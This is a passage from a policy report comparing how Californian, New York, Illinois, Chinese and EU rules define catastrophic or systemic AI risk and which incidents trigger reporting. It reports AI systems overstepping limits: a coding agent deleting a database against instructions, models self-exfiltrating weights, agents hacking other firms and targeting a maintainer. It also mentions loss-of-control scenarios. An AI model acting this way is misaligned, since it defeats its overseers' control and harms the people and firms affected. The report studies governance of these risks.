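The 50-casualty figure applies directly only to the second kind. A loss of control counts if it causes a single injury, such as a broken arm. The fourth kind requires no injury, and Gomez and colleagues identify it as the only trigger in the law that doesn't depend on confirmed harm.

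They also include property damage among the outcomes that make a theft of weights reportable, but that wording comes from the law's whistleblower protections. The reporting duty is narrower. If thieves used a stolen model to steal $2 billion from bank accounts and nobody was hurt, the theft of the weights would not itself be reportable. The developer would have to report only if the bank theft met the definition of a catastrophic risk, for example because the model had worked unsupervised.

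The second category does not make clear whether it covers an incident that could have caused more than 50 casualties but caused fewer. Suppose a model helps an attacker make a nerve agent that could kill hundreds, but the wind disperses it and 12 people end up in hospital. The state could argue that the harm resulted from a catastrophic risk, while the developer's lawyers could argue that no catastrophe materialised.

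As an example of an incident to report immediately, the committee's analysis describes a developer detecting that its model helped develop a bioweapon. But if nobody has released the weapon, it is hard to see which category of incident would apply. Legislators had limited some categories to events that result in harm, one of several changes the analysis attributes to opponents' concerns. The reporting duty therefore works least well as an alarm before harm occurs, when a warning would help most.

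### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, originally set a higher casualty threshold but applied more widely. It defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damages to "rights in money or property", whether or not the harm came from a single incident. Developers would also have had to report a theft of model weights even if it had not injured anyone, as long as the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

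Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the law into line with California's. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), has the same two figures as SB 53 and the same pathways and exclusions. The amendments roughly halved the casualty threshold, which on its own makes the law stricter, but they also added the words "single incident" and dropped the duty to report a theft that has not yet hurt anyone.

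Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's thresholds, and *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) calls the three definitions of catastrophic risk "virtually identical". The laws differ in enforcement.

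| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety plans and audits from January 2028 |
| Usual time to report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

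All three laws draw partly on SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* lists the bill's critical harms, which included "mass casualties", without a number, and damage of at least $500 million. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. SB 53 has a similar limit. If a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations helped someone kill 500 people, its developer would not have to report the incident under the law.

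### Harm to civilisation, without numbers

Congress set a far higher threshold, without figures, in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. The Act's wording covers events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization" at the global scale (quoted in Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025, *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*).

On the four tests, this definition is nearly the reverse of California's. It requires worldwide effects, so spread is essential. "Set back" suggests damage that societies cannot quickly repair, which resembles the capacity test, though for the whole world rather than any one country. The only measure of harm is the word "significantly", and trust is again missing.

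An AI failure that blacked out North America for a month could kill many thousands of people and would clearly threaten the societies there. Reasonable officials could still disagree for more than a month about whether it had set back civilisation at the global scale. The federal definition suits planners considering the very worst events, but it is useless for deciding whom to alert. It also leaves an enormous gap above the state thresholds, in which a country could suffer terribly without the incident meeting the federal definition.

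### China's four levels

China has tried to fit AI into its existing emergency system. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents, but officials can't tell from a listing alone how serious an incident has to be to qualify. That September, a national standards committee issued a more detailed guide for generative AI services. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, the guide sorts incidents, from AI-generated cyberattacks to model tampering, into ten categories and four levels of severity. It also sets out what to do before, during and after an incident.

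The Chinese State Council's 2007 regulations on reporting and investigating workplace accidents grade accidents on four levels by deaths, serious injuries or direct economic loss. An accident needs to meet the threshold for only one of these measures to qualify for a level.

| Grade | Deaths | Serious injuries | Direct economic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Fewer than 3 | Fewer than 10 | Under 10 million yuan |
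| Relatively serious | 3–9 | 10–49 | 10 million to under 50 million yuan |
| Major | 10–29 | 50–99 | 50 million to under 100 million yuan |
| Especially serious | 30 or more | 100 or more | 100 million yuan or more |

The paper mill collapse in Longview, which killed 11 people, would be graded major in China. The top grade starts at 100 million yuan in damage (roughly $14 million), about a seventieth of California's figure. Unlike California, China gives deaths more weight than injuries, and one death counts as much as three to five serious injuries. The grades are for workplace accidents and measure only harm. Officials grading an AI failure might reasonably use other criteria, because a failure that stops payments in ten provinces may injure nobody.

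*Frontier Safety Policies* comes closer to the spread test by defining AI catastrophes as exceptionally destructive events that persistently affect many people over a wide area. It estimates that such an event would cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. The paper describes this definition as consistent with both SB 53 and the top tier of China's plan for natural disaster relief. It matches SB 53 only loosely, because the California law does not require the harm to be widespread or lasting.

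Some Chinese researchers want to act before an AI model causes any harm. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a voluntary framework that sets "yellow lines" and "red lines" for what a model can do. A model that makes it easier to obtain harmful biological agents crosses a red line, which can lead to limits on its development or release even if nobody has misused it. Such lines can give a much earlier warning than a casualty count, but they don't measure the state of the society around the model.

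### Apollo Research's scale for loss of control

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research found no agreed definition of "loss of control" over AI. The definition in a bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, while other definitions require that humans have no clear path to regaining control.

The researchers therefore looked at scenarios instead. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four published definitions, and kept the 12 concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction. The others included engineered pandemics, failures of critical infrastructure, a large war and a cyberattack.

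The scale has two axes. *Severity* is how many people an event affects and how badly. *Persistence* is how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more harm and to interrupt the harmful process it has started. Stix and colleagues used economic damage as a stand-in for both, and converted D dollars of damage into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(D) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴).

An event that costs $1 scores 0 and one that costs $550 trillion scores 100. Each tenfold increase in damage adds about 6.8 points. Two boundaries divide the scale into three classes:

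- *Deviation* is a failure that does little harm and is easy to contain, such as an AI coding agent deleting a company's database against instructions.
- *Bounded loss of control* does great damage but people can eventually contain it. Eight of the 12 scenarios fell here.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

The lower boundary of $1.4 billion, or 62 points, is the US Strategic National Risk Assessment's $1 billion threshold for a cyberattack on data, adjusted for inflation. That was the assessment's highest economic threshold. If the researchers had used its $100 million threshold for physical cyberattacks, also adjusted for inflation, the boundary would have been about 55 points. None of the 12 scenarios would have changed class, because even the least expensive cost about $30 billion, but many real incidents might have changed class.

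The scale does not separately measure persistence, which concerns whether anyone can stop the harm and so might have linked the scale to the capacity and spread tests. Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate on both axes, so every scenario gets two identical scores and all the points lie on a diagonal. They argue that the two axes are nearly equivalent for the scenarios they plotted, because harm that is hard to interrupt lasts longer and costs more.

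That assumption can fail badly for a real incident. If an AI system has copied itself to thousands of servers and nobody can remove it, but it has cost only $20 million so far, it scores 50 for persistence. A six-hour outage that ended by itself but cost $20 billion scores 70 for persistence. An assessor using the scale would do better to record the time until containment next to the dollar figure, or to note that nobody knows how to contain the incident.

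The dollar figures are also rough. Half of the estimates came from existing work on the same or similar events, and the other half from the researchers' own quick calculations. Scenarios with several estimates have error bars showing a 50 percent confidence interval, which would miss the true value half the time even under ideal conditions. The two scenarios with only one estimate have no bars. Some bars are too small to see, but this is partly because the logarithmic scale shrinks them. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten moves a point by less than seven places out of 100.

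Stix and colleagues also dropped scenarios that were too uncertain to price, and those may include some of the most worrying ones. They acknowledge that none of their boundaries is exact and that economic damage may be an imperfect proxy. They infer from the lack of scenarios with little economic damage that "loss of control" should not cover minor failures. But people who write about future disasters have little reason to describe small ones, which may explain why such scenarios are missing. The researchers also allow that some deviations may be early warnings of something larger.

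### Ten hospitals and one outage

Two hypothetical cases show how much these definitions depend on a few words. In the first, a criminal instructs a frontier model to attack hospital computers and leaves it unsupervised. Over a month, it disables equipment at ten hospitals, and 20 patients at each are seriously injured. In the second, the criminal uses the model to shut down a cloud-computing company for three days. Engineers restore everything, and no data is lost or machines broken, but the company's customers lose $5 billion in business.

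| Definition | Ten attacks, 200 serious injuries | Outage, $5 billion in lost business |
|---|---|---|
| California, Illinois and the amended New York law | Meets the threshold only if the ten attacks are one incident | Meets it only if lost business is property |
| New York's first version | Meets it | Arguably meets it |
| Chinese workplace grades | "Relatively serious" separately, "especially serious" together | Depends on what counts as direct loss |
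| Apollo Research's scale | 56, a deviation, at $1 million per injury | 66, bounded loss of control |
| Federal Act of 2022 | Far too small | Far too small |

Neither SB 53 nor the laws modelled on it define "incident". The state could argue that ten attacks by one criminal, using one model in one campaign, are a single incident with 200 casualties. The developer could answer that attacks on ten dates at ten sites are ten incidents, because otherwise the word "single" in the law would have no meaning. If the developer is right, the worst incident has 20 casualties, fewer than half the number required.

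This decides whether the developer has to report the injuries. Nobody stole the weights, and the model never escaped its user's control or deceived its developer, so the injuries must be reported only if they count as harm from a catastrophic risk. If the criminal had lost control of the model first, one injured patient would have been enough to require a report.

New York's first version would have covered the ten attacks more easily, despite its higher casualty threshold, because it counted their casualties together, for a total of 200. The state would still have had to show that the developer could have foreseen the misuse and reasonably prevented it.

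The developer also has some duties under California's wording, because a catastrophic *risk* can exist before any attack is large enough to meet the threshold. Suppose each attack has a 2 percent chance of seriously injuring more than 50 people. Over ten attacks, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. A developer that learned of the first few attacks would have good reason to treat this risk as foreseeable and material in its safety plan, even if no attack ever met the threshold.

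Whether the outage counts depends on what "property" means. SB 53 defines it as "tangible or intangible property", which covers more than buildings and machines. Stolen money would count, and deleted data probably would too. A shop's lost sales are harder to include, because a shop does not normally own sales it has yet to make. A lawyer for the state might argue that legislators excluded lost equity by name and could have done the same for lost revenue. The other side would reply that expected revenue needed no exclusion because, unlike shares, it was never property.

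The committee's analysis still describes the threshold in one place as damage to "rights in money or property", the phrase from New York's first version. That wording gives the state a somewhat better argument, though lost sales are not obviously a "right" in money. On the narrower reading, a theft of $1.1 billion would count as a catastrophe, but an outage that cost five times as much would not. That is backwards for a test of threats to society, because a theft mostly moves wealth from one person to another, while the outage stops people from working.

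### Why legislators wanted fixed numbers

Supporters of these laws wanted duties that a company could check for itself. Legislators wrote in SB 53's opening findings that reporting has to be mandatory, standardised and objective. Hochul also complained that New York's first bill was vague. Because the three states share a threshold, a developer that prepares for one state's definition has prepared for all three. These states have about 20 percent of the US population but, by lawmakers' estimates in Capitol News Illinois (2026), about 40 percent of the US AI market, which makes their definition close to a national one.

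Casualty and damage thresholds also exclude trivial incidents. SB 53 does not define "evading the control" of a user, and on a literal reading of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a chatbot that ignores a request for a short answer has already escaped control. A threshold of 51 injuries excludes that chatbot, however "control" is defined.

Gomez and colleagues accept that the figures give clear trigger points but object to what they exclude. Their example is a data breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm. It would injure nobody in the usual sense and cost far less than $1 billion, so it would meet neither threshold. SB 53's supporters can fairly answer that it adds to existing laws, under which a company could still face penalties for the breach. But those laws may not require anyone to tell the state's emergency office.

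A graded severity scale can miss harm that is broad but moderate in every category as easily as a single threshold can. Gomez and colleagues tested their five-level scheme on ten incidents. Five met the criteria for international escalation, two for a lesser alert, and three required no action. Two of the ten, a flood of non-consensual deepfakes and psychological harm among chatbot users, reached level 3 in several categories but level 4 in none, although regulators clearly treated them as severe. The scheme could escalate them only by grouping many small harms into one case.

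Inflation will also gradually lower the damage threshold in real terms, while the casualty threshold stays the same. If inflation is 3 percent a year, $1 billion in ten years will buy what about $740 million buys today, so smaller losses will meet the threshold without any vote to change it. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this requirement does not cover "catastrophic risk".

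Legislators could keep both figures and change the definitions of "incident" and "property". A rule like the one for recurring failures in the EU's DORA would treat the ten attacks as one incident, which would settle the hospital case. Adding lost revenue to "property" would cover the outage, but a company can exaggerate lost sales far more easily than the cost of a burnt-out server, and some of those sales will have gone to competitors who stayed open.

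## AI definitions that look at reach and spread

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on the developers of the most capable AI models because harm from these models could reach a great many people. The Act calls this danger "systemic risk" and sets no threshold in casualties or money. It uses a separate term, "serious incident", for harm that has already happened. A model can pose a systemic risk for years without causing a serious incident, and many serious incidents, such as a single death, are too small to threaten a society.

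### "Systemic risk" clause by clause

Under Article 3(65) of the Act, which the European Commission's *Article 3* reproduces, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. These models can perform many different tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

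The bar therefore rises whenever a developer releases a better model. Suppose only the best model of 2024 could guide an amateur through a cyberattack, but by 2026 a dozen free models can. The danger has probably grown, since more people can get that help, but the definition may no longer cover it because it isn't specific to the most advanced models. California's exclusion of information that people can find elsewhere has a similar effect.

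The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". On a literal reading, a model that half of Europe's companies depend on could qualify through its reach alone, before anyone has identified a harm. Society as a whole is only one of the five listed things, so a danger to public health could count even if courts, banks and schools kept working. The Act gives no measure of "significant". The EU passed the Act largely under its power to harmonise the rules of its internal market, which may explain why the test refers to the market.

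Finally, the harm must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which is the series of companies between a model's developer and the people who use its output. If a software firm builds a model into a product that 300 hospitals use, one fault in the model can reach all 300. This is a common-mode failure rather than a cascade. The Act's wording fits less well with failures that pass between sectors with no AI supplier in common, which the coupling test also covers.

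*Recital 110* of the Act comes closer to the coupling test. A recital is an introductory passage that guides how courts read a law. This one, as copied on an unofficial website about the Act run by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, lists major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes among the possible systemic risks. It ends with the risk of a chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city", field of activity or community. "Up to" sets no minimum, so these words would not exclude a chain reaction within a single district.

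### A threshold for models

Regulators need a way to tell which models have high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. For most language models, engineers can estimate this number as

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it takes 1.2 × 10²⁵, and the presumption applies.

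This figure has the advantage that a developer can calculate it before anyone has used the model. Another recital, also on the Future of Life Institute site, states that thresholds should be strong predictors of a model's capabilities and the associated systemic risk. But the figure only describes how a company made the model, so it is the same whether the model has ten users or 100 million, and it doesn't change after a disaster. An official can use it to find out who has legal duties, but not to judge an incident.

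The Act partly remedies this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold after considering other criteria, including its reach. Under an annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The number of users still doesn't measure harm, but it is a better indication than the threshold of how widely a fault could spread.

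Experts who drafted the EU's detailed guidance have objected that the compute threshold will soon cover too many models. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they wrote the guidance for about 5 to 15 companies, while estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. The definition depends on what the most advanced models can do at the time, but the threshold is fixed, so an ageing model can stay above it long after better models have overtaken it. The experts suggested raising the threshold, adding measures of capability, or giving companies a quick way to contest the presumption.

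### How the Code of Practice identifies a systemic risk

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The code turns the definition into a procedure for finding systemic risks. Developers that don't sign it have to show compliance in some other way (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

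An appendix to the Code lists three "essential" characteristics, which restate the Act: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale across the value chain. The appendix also lists six "contributing" characteristics, some of which resemble the tests for a threat to society.

| Contributing characteristic | What it means | Closest test |
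|---|---|---|
| Capability-dependent | The risk grows with what models can do | None |
| Reach-dependent | The risk grows with how widely people use the model | Spread |
| High velocity | Harm may arrive faster than anyone can respond | Capacity |
| Compounding or cascading | The risk can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions | Spread |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | Repair takes extraordinary effort, money or time, or is impossible | Capacity |
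| Asymmetric impact | A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm | None |

The Code doesn't weight these six or require any particular number of them, so a risk can qualify without a cascade or irreversible damage. Two analysts could apply the list honestly and disagree about the same risk. The companies make the first judgment about their own models, but they must send their reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them.

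Four risks leave less room for argument, because every company that signs the Code has to assess them:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model;
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

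This list does not include accidental failures of critical infrastructure. A faulty update written by a widely used model would not clearly match any of the four items, or any of California's pathways. A company might still identify such a risk through the Code's open-ended search, though this depends largely on its own staff. The search's examples include major accidents, critical sectors, economic security and public mental health.

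A company has to write scenarios for the risks it identifies and decide how much risk is acceptable. It usually does this by setting tiers of model capability, including at least one that its current models have not reached. It also estimates when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. This forecast gives the AI Office some warning of a dangerous capability, although it comes from the company building the model.

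### Deadlines for reporting

The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which vary with the kind of harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

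The reporting period starts when the company learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The company must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then submit a final report within 60 days.

A death has a longer reporting deadline than a broken power grid. This order is reasonable if the aim is to catch failures that may spread, though it makes little sense as a ranking of harm. Even the two-day deadline for the grid is slow for that purpose. In the earlier example of a substation fire, the phones and the water supply failed within a day, so the report could have arrived after both failures. It would help the AI Office investigate, but the people restoring the power would need a warning from somebody else.

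The five-day deadline applies to a theft of model weights that has not yet injured anyone, which the American state laws mostly do not cover. It also applies to "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of secure storage.

A company may have to reassess its safety framework if a near miss suggests that the risks are unacceptable, but none of the four deadlines applies to near misses.

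### What makes an incident serious

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

1. a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
2. a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
3. a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
4. serious harm to property or the environment.

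The Act's definition has no category for cybersecurity breaches, unlike the Code's, so a theft of model weights that has not yet hurt anyone fits the Code better than the Act. Under the Act, disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible, as on the OECD's ladder, but violations of fundamental rights don't have to meet any threshold of seriousness. A three-day failure of every cash machine in Spain might therefore not be a serious incident, but it could be one if a company's hiring software unlawfully rejects a single applicant because of her ethnic origin.

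The rights category is also hard to apply. Gomez and colleagues point out that a developer would have to list all the relevant obligations, work out what breaches each one, and find signs of a breach in its own data. A developer can see that its model ranked one applicant below another, but usually not the employer's reasons or the other evidence in the case.

In September 2025 the Commission published draft guidance on these terms. The law firm Hunton reports that misclassifications, large drops in accuracy and downtime can all count as an incident or malfunction. Indirect harm counts too. Jones Walker, another law firm, gives the example of a doctor who makes a decision that harms a patient after a system produces a wrong medical analysis. For property, the draft's criteria are how significant the damaged property is and whether the damage is permanent, according to Taylor Wessing (2025).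 For the environment, the draft refers to existing EU directives, which presume irreversible or long-lasting damage to ecosystems.

This partly answers what DLA Piper (2025) describes as broad industry criticism that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague. It gives companies factors to weigh, but factors such as "significance" still have no numerical threshold.

The draft has a narrower scope than the definition. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) notes that it deals with Article 73, which requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report to national authorities. High-risk systems are those for sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring or running critical infrastructure. Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, separately requires developers of models with systemic risk to report to the AI Office "without undue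 delay". The Commission has published a template for those reports. The same failure could therefore require two reports, one from the company that built the product and one from the developer of the model inside it.

### The rules at the end of 2026

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the main rules for high-risk systems will apply from December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses, and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. The postponed sections include the test for which systems are high-risk, so the duty to report incidents in such systems probably has little practical effect until those sections apply, even though the duty is in another part of the Act.

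The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their developers since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*. The wording of the systemic risk definition has not changed. For now, the EU can enforce its rules on the developers of the largest models, but it mostly cannot enforce its rules on the products that companies build with those models.

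The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, some about the safety and monitoring of models (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked other firms. Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered these cases. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) records that by late November the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

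These cases have raised the question of which incidents count as "serious". OpenAI sent the Commission a report after thousands of agents had used a German wiki as a shared noticeboard, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). It filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems". Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* comments that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident has to be. Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026) argues that an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was reportable, but that future incidents may not be.

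### Why tie the risk to one product?

In finance and risk governance, "systemic risk" usually means the risk that a whole system will break down. The EU's definition keeps the ideas of reach and spread but does not require a breakdown, and it ties the risk to one class of product.

The best reason for this is that a law has to place duties on someone. The AI Office can demand documents from a developer, test its model and fine it, but it can't fine an interaction between a power grid, a phone network and 40 software suppliers. The AI Act requires at least one company to look for the danger, and that company can often correct a fault for every user at once. Because the Act's duties don't depend on a breakdown, they also start early enough to prevent one.

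But a danger to a whole system need not come from any of the most capable models. Suppose 20 electricity suppliers each use a small AI model to charge customers' cars when power is cheapest. All 20 models pick the same moment, and 500,000 cars start drawing 7 kilowatts each. Demand jumps by

500,000 × 7 kW = 3.5 million kW, or 3.5 gigawatts,

roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors, and the grid may not be able to respond in time. Every model has worked as its designers intended, and none is anywhere near 10²⁵ operations. No developer had a duty to look for this risk under the systemic-risk rules. If one of the most advanced models had controlled all the cars, its developer might have had one, although the jump in demand would have been the same.

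The Code partly addresses this by listing collusion, poor coordination and conflict with other AI systems as possible sources of risk. Developers must therefore consider how their own models might interact with others, but they do not have to monitor a market full of other companies' models. Gomez and colleagues also note that, although the Act recognises that risks can propagate, it creates no procedure for detecting a pattern across separate incidents.

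Other EU laws would partly cover the charging problem, because an electricity supplier has duties as an operator of critical infrastructure, whatever software it uses. Someone would still have to notice that 20 suppliers' models behave alike, and each supplier can see only its own model.

Carey (2025) offers a different criticism of the definition in *Regulating Uncertainty*, arguing that the Act builds uncertainty into the law instead of resolving it. Systemic risk becomes a flexible but uncertain legal category. Flexibility is useful when models change every few months, but the uncertainty means that a developer may learn how the AI Office interprets "significant impact" only after an investigation has begun.

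### Other meanings of "systemic"

The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain, uses the term "systemic risk" differently. Its first full edition, published in January 2025, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Here, systemic risks are the broad effects of using AI across society, as opposed to risks that come directly from one model's capabilities.

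| Danger | EU Code of Practice | International AI Safety Report (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological attack | Named systemic risk | Malicious use |
| Large-scale cyberattacks | Named systemic risk | Malicious use |
| Manipulation of public opinion | Named systemic risk | Malicious use |
| Loss of control | Named systemic risk | Malfunction |
| Widespread job losses | Not named | Systemic risk |
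| Many sectors relying on a few models | Not named | Systemic risk |

All four of the EU's named risks fall outside the report's systemic category, so two advisers using respectable sources could give a minister lists of systemic AI risks with nothing in common. The report's concern about many sectors relying on a few models is much closer to the coupling test than any of the EU's four. Job losses are closer to a standing harm, since they may build up over years without a single event to report.

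Academic researchers have taken an even broader view. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), by Risto Uuk and colleagues, reviewed 86 papers and identified 13 categories of risk, including democracy, the environment, warfare and loss of control, along with 50 sources of risk. A planner can use such a list to check for overlooked risks, but it doesn't help much in judging severity, because a category such as "economy" covers anything from one bankrupt industry to a depression.

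A second approach sorts cases by the harm they cause and has no separate "systemic" label. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) describe one such scheme, with seven domains and 24 subdomains, from the MIT AI Risk Repository. They find it useful to have several classifications because each helps answer a different question. They worry more about conflicting definitions, because definitions determine what a company must legally do.

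### One wrong answer in 6,000 firms

Suppose 6,000 small firms in five EU countries use assistants built on the same advanced model to calculate wages. After an update, the model misapplies a tax rule. The firms have an average of 25 employees, so 150,000 people are each underpaid by €60 that month, a total of €9 million.

A shared model can make many firms fail at once, even when it doesn't change the average number of errors. If 6,000 firms each had their own accountant with a 1 percent chance of a mistake in any month, about 60 firms would get it wrong in a typical month, and hardly ever more than 90. If all 6,000 rely on one model that has a 1 percent chance of failing in any month, the long-run average is still 60 firms a month, but all 6,000 fail together in about one month out of 100 and none fail in the rest. Tax offices and banks that could easily handle 60 corrections might struggle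 with 6,000.

Most of the definition of systemic risk seems to fit. The model has wide reach, and the error has spread down the value chain to thousands of firms. It is harder to show that the risk is "specific to" high-impact capabilities, because a much weaker model could misread the same tax rule, and would probably do so more often. The developer could argue that this risk falls as models improve, which is the opposite of the Code's "capability-dependent" characteristic. The AI Office could answer that the firms stopped checking the wages only because the model was so good. Both arguments are reasonable, but the developer's is closer to the text.

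It is probably not a serious incident either. Nobody has died, payroll is not normally critical infrastructure, and employers can make up the missing €60 the following month. The loss might count as serious harm to property if somebody added up all €9 million, but the Act doesn't require that. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem how to count the harm when one model affects many people through many separate deployments. The Code lets a company combine similar incidents in one report, but only if each is serious on its own.

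Changing what the model gets wrong changes the answers.

| The same wrong output in thousands of firms | Systemic risk? | Serious incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Wages €60 too low | Doubtful | Probably not |
| Unlawful rejection of job applicants because of ethnic origin | Doubtful | Yes |
| A wrong drug dose that kills one patient | Doubtful | Yes |
| A security flaw in code that the firms let the model write unsupervised | Arguable | Not until it leads to harm |

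The security flaw is the strongest candidate for a systemic risk, because firms may trust only the most advanced models to write code without supervision, and one attacker could exploit the flaw everywhere at once. It is also the one case where nobody has to report anything at first. If the AI Office accepted that trust in a model depends on its capabilities, the drug error could be both a systemic risk and a serious incident.

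The company that sold the payroll assistant might have no duty to report even after December 2027. Under draft Commission guidelines from May 2026, summarised in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, and it is not high-risk if that purpose matches none of the listed uses. The list covers recruitment and the management of workers, but calculating tax on wages is probably neither.

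Somebody would also have to notice the pattern. Each employer sees one small mistake and may blame its own staff. Only the developer can see that 6,000 firms asked similar questions and got the same wrong answer, and its automatic monitors may not treat a plausible tax calculation as a fault. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. If the developer quietly corrects the tax rule, the AI Office may never learn that one update can reach 6,000 payrolls in a day, and the next error that spreads this way may be harder to put right.

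## Six incidents put through the tests

The payroll case is fairly easy to judge because every figure in it is invented and therefore known. Real incidents have missing figures and disputed causes. Gomez and colleagues found no earlier study that had tested escalation rules for AI on real incidents, so they wrote a set of criteria and applied it to ten incidents. They compared the results with the law as of April 2026.

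### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues started from 27 features that existing rules use to grade incidents in AI, public health, finance, cybersecurity and nuclear safety. They kept those that recur across several sets of rules and that somebody could check with the information available early on. An assessor asks the resulting questions in this order:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
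2. Does an existing exemption cover it, such as one for military systems?
3. Did an AI system help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone take a model's weights, or did the developer lose control?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor judges them together.
5. Is the harm of a recognised kind, and has it reached level 4 ("severe") or level 5 ("catastrophic")?
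6. Do several countries have to coordinate to contain it?
7. Has permanent damage in one country had effects in others?
8. Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

Assessors *escalate* an incident that requires international coordination, issue an *alert* when governments should share information or offer support, and *discard* an incident that needs no international response. If the answer to the third question is yes, they escalate at once, even if nobody has been harmed. Otherwise, an incident generally has to reach level 4 and cross borders to be escalated.

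The fifth question tests for harm and the sixth for spread. No question is devoted to capacity, because the study treats a country's lack of capacity as one reason for coordinating across borders. None of the eight questions measures public trust.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored espionage with the help of Claude Code | Escalate |
| Sexualised deepfakes made with Grok | Escalate |
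| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| Psychological harm among chatbot users | Escalate |
| AI agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer | Alert |
| Alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin | Discard |
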